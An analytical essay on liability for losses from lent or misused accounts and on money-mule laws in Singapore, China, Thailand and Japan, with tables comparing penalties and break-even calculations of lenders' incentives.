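Suppose someone uses a verified account on an online marketplace to sell a nonexistent excavator for $10,000. The money is gone, and nobody can identify the seller. The account holder had no part in the listing, but she may have left her password on her desk, rented out the account, or given her password to a caller who pretended to work for the marketplace. Assume that if she isn't liable, the marketplace refunds the buyer.

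| Rule | Password left on the desk | Account rented out | Holder deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder pays for everything | Holder | Holder | Holder |
| Holder pays if careless | Holder | Holder | Marketplace, unless she was careless to believe the caller |
| Holder pays if she gave access | Marketplace | Holder | Marketplace, if access gained by fraud doesn't count |
| Service pays | Marketplace | Marketplace | Marketplace |

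The deceived holder does worst when holders pay for every loss. She may lose $10,000 because of a convincing phone call, even though she gained nothing and could not have known about the excavator. The carelessness rule protects her only if the court is sympathetic, and the access rule only if it includes an exception for fraud. She is safest when the service pays, but that rule also gives the most protection to the holder who rented out her own account.

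If the holder has only $1,500, the buyer recovers that much and loses the other $8,500 wherever the table lists the holder as bearing the loss. These shortfalls add up over many cases. Suppose there are 100 such losses, 30 involving careless holders, 50 involving renters and 20 involving holders who were deceived but not careless. Each holder can pay $1,500.

| Rule | Holders pay | Marketplace pays | Buyers lose | Marketplace's net cost if it must refund buyers first |
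|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder pays for everything | $150,000 | $0 | $850,000 | $850,000 |
| Holder pays if careless | $120,000 | $200,000 | $680,000 | $880,000 |
| Holder pays if she gave access | $75,000 | $500,000 | $425,000 | $925,000 |
| Service pays | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

When holders have little money, it matters a great deal who pays the buyer first. If the marketplace must refund every buyer and then collect what it can from the holders, its net cost varies by only $150,000 among the four rules, so it would have a strong reason to detect lent accounts under any of them. With a million customers, it could also cover the whole $1 million by charging each a dollar, but honest customers would then be paying for the renters.

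A refund-first version of the access rule, with an exception for holders who were deceived or coerced, seems the best of these options. It protects buyers and those holders, and lets the marketplace recover money from people who chose to rent out their accounts. But it works only if the marketplace can tell renters from victims, and renters have an incentive to claim they were tricked.

Liability also deters poor account holders less. Suppose a holder earns $115 a month by renting out her account and faces a 2 percent chance each month of being held liable for a $10,000 loss. If she could pay all of it, her expected loss would be $200 a month, which is more than the rent. If she has only $1,500 to lose, her expected loss is $30 a month, so she comes out ahead by $85 on average.

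## Penalties for lending an account

Liability may not deter an account holder who has little to lose, but she can still go to prison. To convict her of helping with fraud or money laundering, prosecutors usually have to show that she knew something about the crime, and many people who lend their accounts deliberately avoid asking how they will be used. Police in Singapore investigated more than 19,000 money mules between 2020 and 2022, but only 236 cases ended in prosecution, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Amendments to Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes*. Singapore, China, Thailand and Japan have responded with laws against handing over an account, which require less proof of what the account holder knew.

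### Four countries' laws

Singapore's new offenses took effect on February 8, 2024. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Amendments to the Computer Misuse Act* (2024), an account holder can be guilty of helping someone keep criminal proceeds if she let that person use or control her payment account without taking reasonable steps to find out why. She has a defense if she proves that she neither knew nor had reason to believe the money came from crime. Someone who moves the money herself despite her suspicions faces up to five years in prison.

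Singapore also punishes people who give away access to Singpass, the national digital identity, which can be used to open bank accounts. This is an offence only if the user knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that the purpose was to commit or assist a crime. Courts presume this if the user gained anything from the disclosure or didn't take reasonable steps to find out the recipient's identity and location.

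Since December 30, 2025, courts have also been able to sentence scam mules to caning, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025* (2025). Caning can apply even to someone who didn't know her Singpass login would be used in a scam, if she had reason to expect some crime and did too little to prevent it.

China's law comes closest to punishing the handover of an account alone. The *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2022) forbids people to "illegally trade, lease, or lend" bank, payment or internet accounts, and doesn't say that the lender must know of any crime. It also forbids helping with real-name verification, which seems to cover passing a face scan for a borrower. The police can penalize these acts without a criminal trial. Taking part in the fraud itself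 is a separate, more serious offense.

The Office of the Council of State of Thailand's *Emergency Decree on Measures for the Prevention and Suppression of Technological Crimes* (2023) makes a lender guilty if she knew or should have known that someone would use the account for a crime. People who recruit lenders face two to five years in prison. Thailand amended the decree in April 2025 (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Thailand Amends Emergency Decree on Technology Crime*, 2025). The telecom regulator has since warned that criminals are paying people, including children, to register phone numbers (The Nation, *NBTC warns mule SIM openers face up to 3 years in jail*, 2026).

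In Japan, someone who is paid to hand over her bank card or login, and has no good reason to do so, can be punished even if she doesn't know of a crime. This applies to temporary loans too, as the lawyer 渡邉 (2026) explains in *改正犯罪収益移転防止法の全体像*. In July 2026, Japan raised the maximum prison term for this offence from one year to three and the maximum fine from ¥1 million to ¥5 million.

The last column of the table shows how each law applies to the retired mother, who lets her son pay timber merchants from her account and charges him nothing.

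| Law | What the lender must know | Maximum penalty for lending | Limits on holding accounts | The retired mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, payment accounts | Nothing, if she failed to ask why the other person wanted the account, but she can prove she had no reason for suspicion | 3 years and S$50,000, plus 12 strokes of the cane if the money came from a scam | Police can restrict online banking, cards and cash machines | Not guilty, because the money isn't criminal |
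| Singapore, Singpass | That the purpose was criminal, or reasonable grounds to believe so | 3 years and S$10,000, plus 12 strokes in scam cases | The same, with limits on Singpass to follow | Not the target, since the ministry says the offense isn't meant for family help |
| China | No stated requirement | A fine of 10 times the proceeds, or 200,000 yuan if they are under 20,000 yuan; 15 days' detention in serious cases | Authorities can restrict existing accounts and suspend new services | Unclear, because the law doesn't define "illegally" |
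| Thailand | That someone would use the account for a crime, or facts from which she should have known | 3 years and 300,000 baht | None in the 2023 decree | Not guilty, because she had no reason to expect a crime |
| Japan, paid lending | Nothing about a crime | 3 years and ¥5 million, or 5 years and ¥10 million if done as a business | Other banks may refuse her | Not guilty of paid lending, because her son doesn't pay her |

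### Holders who send the money themselves

Japanese criminals had begun avoiding the ban on selling accounts by using mules who keep their cards and PINs and enter each transfer themselves, so no account changes hands. Since July 10, 2026, Japan has therefore also punished people who make transfers for others in return for payment. The country's Financial Services Agency (2026) calls these offenses "remittance-related crimes." Both the person who makes the transfers and whoever requests them face up to two years in prison and a fine of up to ¥3 million.

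To be guilty, the holder must know that the other person wants to move money which that person or a third party controls. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the money came from a crime. A promise of payment is enough, even if the payment never arrives. The law exempts transfers made for a good reason, such as collecting each guest's share of a restaurant bill.

In the first case, 渡邉 describes a woman in Okinawa who was looking online for a side job when someone offered her ¥5,000 to ¥30,000 a day to pay temporary staff. On July 12, following instructions sent by text message, she allegedly made 37 transfers from her own account to six others, together worth about ¥1.75 million. She was never paid. Her bank noticed the pattern and froze the account, and she went to the police. They referred her case to prosecutors nine days after the transfers, though a referral does not establish guilt.

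She both held and operated the account. Of the laws compared here, this offense depends most directly on who was directing the account, but it doesn't identify that person, whom the police knew only from the messages.

### Prosecutions and scams in Singapore

Singapore's 236 prosecutions in 2020–2022, before it changed the law, averaged about 79 a year. Between September 9 and November 1, 2024, prosecutors charged at least 74 people under the new offenses, according to Singapore Police Force's *At Least 74 Persons Charged Under New CDSA And CMA Laws* (2024). At that pace, they would charge about 500 people in a year, or about six times as many.

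Those eight weeks may have been unusually busy, since the police could have been building up cases over the seven months the offenses had been in force. The earlier figure also counts cases rather than people. Still, a sixfold increase is large enough to suggest that the new offenses made lenders easier to prosecute.

It is much harder to tell whether fewer people lent their accounts. Reported scams and losses were lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to *Second Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill* (Sim, 2025), a minister's speech proposing caning. But sentencing guidelines published in August 2024 had also made prison the normal punishment for handing over an account, and the government was working with companies on other measures against scams. Scammers can also move money through foreign accounts or cryptocurrency, so the number of scams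 could change without any change in lending.

Other evidence suggests that penalties failed to deter many lenders. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Restricting Access To Facilities For Scam Mules* (2025), almost 15 percent of the people who let scammers use their phone lines in 2025 were repeat offenders, and some applied for new lines while under investigation.

The price of a borrowed account would be a useful measure of whether penalties deter lending. If penalties made people less willing to lend, recruiters should have to offer more.

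Japan's higher penalties are too recent to evaluate. Losses to phone and online scams reached a record of more than ¥300 billion in 2025 despite the country's older ban on selling accounts, although they might have been higher without the ban.

### When lending pays

A holder who cares only about money will lend her account when

payment > chance of being caught × loss if caught

Dividing the payment a lender receives by what she would lose if caught gives the break-even chance of being caught. If she thinks her actual chance is higher, she should refuse. The break-even chance varied widely among the three men in the Georgia case, who lent their names to remote workers abroad. The Justice Department gives only minimum figures for what they received, so their true break-even chances may be higher.

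| Defendant | Received at least | Ordered to forfeit | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phagnasay | $3,450 | $681,926 | 0.5% |
| Salazar | $4,500 | $409,876 | 1.1% |
| Travis | $51,397 | $193,265 | 27% |

The three orders add up to about $1.285 million, almost exactly what the deceived companies paid in salaries. So each man apparently had to forfeit everything the companies paid in his name, although most of it went overseas. For Phagnasay, lending his name was a bad bet if he had even a 1 in 200 chance of being caught.

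Travis also went to prison for 12 months. If he would have paid $100,000 to avoid prison, his total loss rises to $293,265 and his break-even chance falls to about 18 percent.

Taking back only the payment doesn't deter a calculating lender, because if caught she is no worse off than if she had refused. In May 2026 the Justice Department announced sentences of 18 months in prison each for two men who had hosted laptops for North Korean workers. Erick Prince had to forfeit $89,000 and Matthew Knoot $15,100, which is what the workers had paid them. Knoot also had to pay $15,100 to the companies. With forfeiture alone, Prince would have broken even if he were certain to be caught, so any deterrent effect in his case had to come from the prison sentence.

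In China, the fine for lending an account can be a multiple of the payment the lender received. If the police confiscate the payment and fine her ten times that amount, she loses 11 times what she gained, so lending breaks even at a 9 percent chance of being caught, whatever the payment was. At the minimum fine, which equals the payment, the break-even chance is 50 percent. For payments below 20,000 yuan, the fine can instead be as high as 200,000 yuan, so someone who lends an account for 500 yuan could have a break-even chance of 0.25 percent.

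### Why people lend anyway

The calculation depends on the lender's estimate of the risk, which may be close to zero. The Georgia defendants lent their names for about three years, and the Justice Department announced their sentences more than three years after they stopped. Each uneventful month would have made the arrangement seem safer. Charges can also be slow to come in Singapore. Singapore Police Force's *Man Charged For Offence Under Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reports that a man was charged in July 2025 over Singpass credentials, in a case that police had learned of in October 2022.

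The real risk may also be low. In one of the Singapore cases from 2024, a man accepted S$2,400 to let a stranger control his Singpass account. The stranger used it to open two bank accounts, which received more than S$337,000. The man went to prison for eight months and had to give up the S$2,400. If he also lost wages of S$2,500 a month while in prison, his total loss was S$22,400. His expected loss would equal the S$2,400 he was paid if his chance of prosecution were about 11 percent. At a chance of 1 in 80, the rate for the mules whom police investigated in 2020–2022, his expected loss would be S$280. The risk for lenders as a whole was lower still, since police don't investigate all of them.

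The penalty would have to cost him more than S$190,000 to deter him at those odds. The existing penalty would deter him if one lender in nine were caught. But improving detection takes more work than setting a new maximum sentence. When Japan's Financial Services Agency surveyed banks in late 2025, it found that they had made progress in telling customers that selling accounts is illegal, but only limited progress on measures that needed new systems, such as detecting suspicious online access and promptly blocking transactions. It also warned that criminals keep targeting the banks with the weakest defenses.

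Some people who lend an account don't know what it will be used for. A man who thinks he is helping a foreign programmer get around a hiring rule may expect to lose the job if caught, but not $681,926. He would then weigh what he is paid against a much smaller loss than the one he risks.

Others may know the penalty but can't pay it. If Phagnasay had only $20,000 to lose, his break-even chance was 17 percent rather than 0.5 percent, and a larger forfeiture order would not have changed it. Courts often can't collect the full amount from bigger offenders either. Oleksandr Didenko, who sold and rented stolen identities to North Korean workers, agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, but the authorities had seized only about $181,438 of it from him and his partners (U.S. Department of Justice, *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*).

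### Who gets punished

People who need money quickly are more likely to accept S$2,400 for a login, so these penalties probably fall disproportionately on the poor. Sim replied, according to Fintech News Singapore, that financial hardship can't justify taking part in scams, and that courts can consider each offender's intent and involvement. That is a fair reason to convict someone who knew what she was doing, but a weaker reason to choose prison or caning over a milder penalty that would also stop her from lending her account again.

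Migrants may have to borrow accounts because they can't open their own. If a migrant pays a friend a small fee to receive his wages in her account, the fee could make this paid lending in Japan, unless she can show a good reason. In Thailand she would be guilty only if she should have expected a crime, though a prosecutor might argue that working without a permit is a crime. Thailand's test still seems fairer to migrants than one based on payment, because people who help each other often exchange money.

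A person deceived into lending an account in Singapore may still have to prove her innocence, although Sim told Parliament that the offenses don't penalize genuine victims. The ministry says the same of people tricked into giving up their Singpass credentials. If a fake employer paid her a first "salary", or if she never learned where the employer was, the court can presume that she knew or should have known the purpose was criminal. She then has to prove otherwise, and whether she can depends on whether she kept the messages.

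The controller often escapes punishment. Minh Vong received 15 months in prison, but John Doe was working from China. Two North Koreans charged in Prince's case are still fugitives. Didenko, a Ukrainian, is an exception. He was arrested in Poland and extradited to the United States, where a court sentenced him to five years.

Sim argues that punishing lenders can still hurt the controller by cutting off the supply of accounts. Making accounts more expensive probably won't be enough. The S$2,400 in the Singpass case was about 0.7 percent of the money that passed through the two bank accounts, so a syndicate could easily pay twice as much. To hurt the syndicate, penalties would have to make accounts hard to find at any price.

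Japan also plans to let police conceal their identity and supply recruiters with decoy accounts, then track how the recruiters use the accounts and stop money from leaving them. The measure is due to take effect by June 2027 and could help investigators trace crimes beyond the person who lent the account.

### Restricting accounts instead

The mildest penalty is losing the lent account, which matters little to someone who had no other use for it. A ban on opening new accounts is more severe and makes it harder to lend again. The Tokyo police (警視庁) leaflet *｢送金バイト｣に罰則を新設！｢口座売買｣の罰則を引上げ* (2026) warns that other institutions may also refuse to open or run accounts for people who sell theirs. Japanese banks plan to start sharing information about misused accounts through a common system in April 2027, which would make it harder for someone whose account was frozen at one bank to open one at another.

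Since October 2025, Singapore has been able to restrict mules' online banking, cards and cash withdrawals, and block them from getting new mobile lines. The restrictions can apply to people who have received only a warning, and to people still under investigation if police think they are likely to help with more scams. The authorities set their extent and length according to the risk.

Because these restrictions don't require a conviction, they can reach many more lenders than prison does. Suppose that the man who took S$2,400 would have paid S$5,000 to avoid a year without online banking and cards, and that police restrict half of the mules they investigate. Once under investigation, he would have an expected loss of S$2,500. That is slightly more than he was paid, and about nine times the S$280 expected loss from an eight-month sentence at the old rate of prosecution.

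The same feature makes mistakes more likely. A deceived woman could lose her cards before any court has heard her side. In Singapore, the police who notify her of the restrictions also handle her appeal. China's law allows people to challenge both the finding and the restrictions, and calls for a way to restore their credit records.

Someone barred from ordinary banking still has to receive wages and pay rent, and may borrow a relative's account to do it. Singapore says it considers basic financial and communication needs when it sets restrictions. One way to meet the financial needs would be to leave the person an account that can receive wages and pay a few approved bills, but can't send money to strangers.
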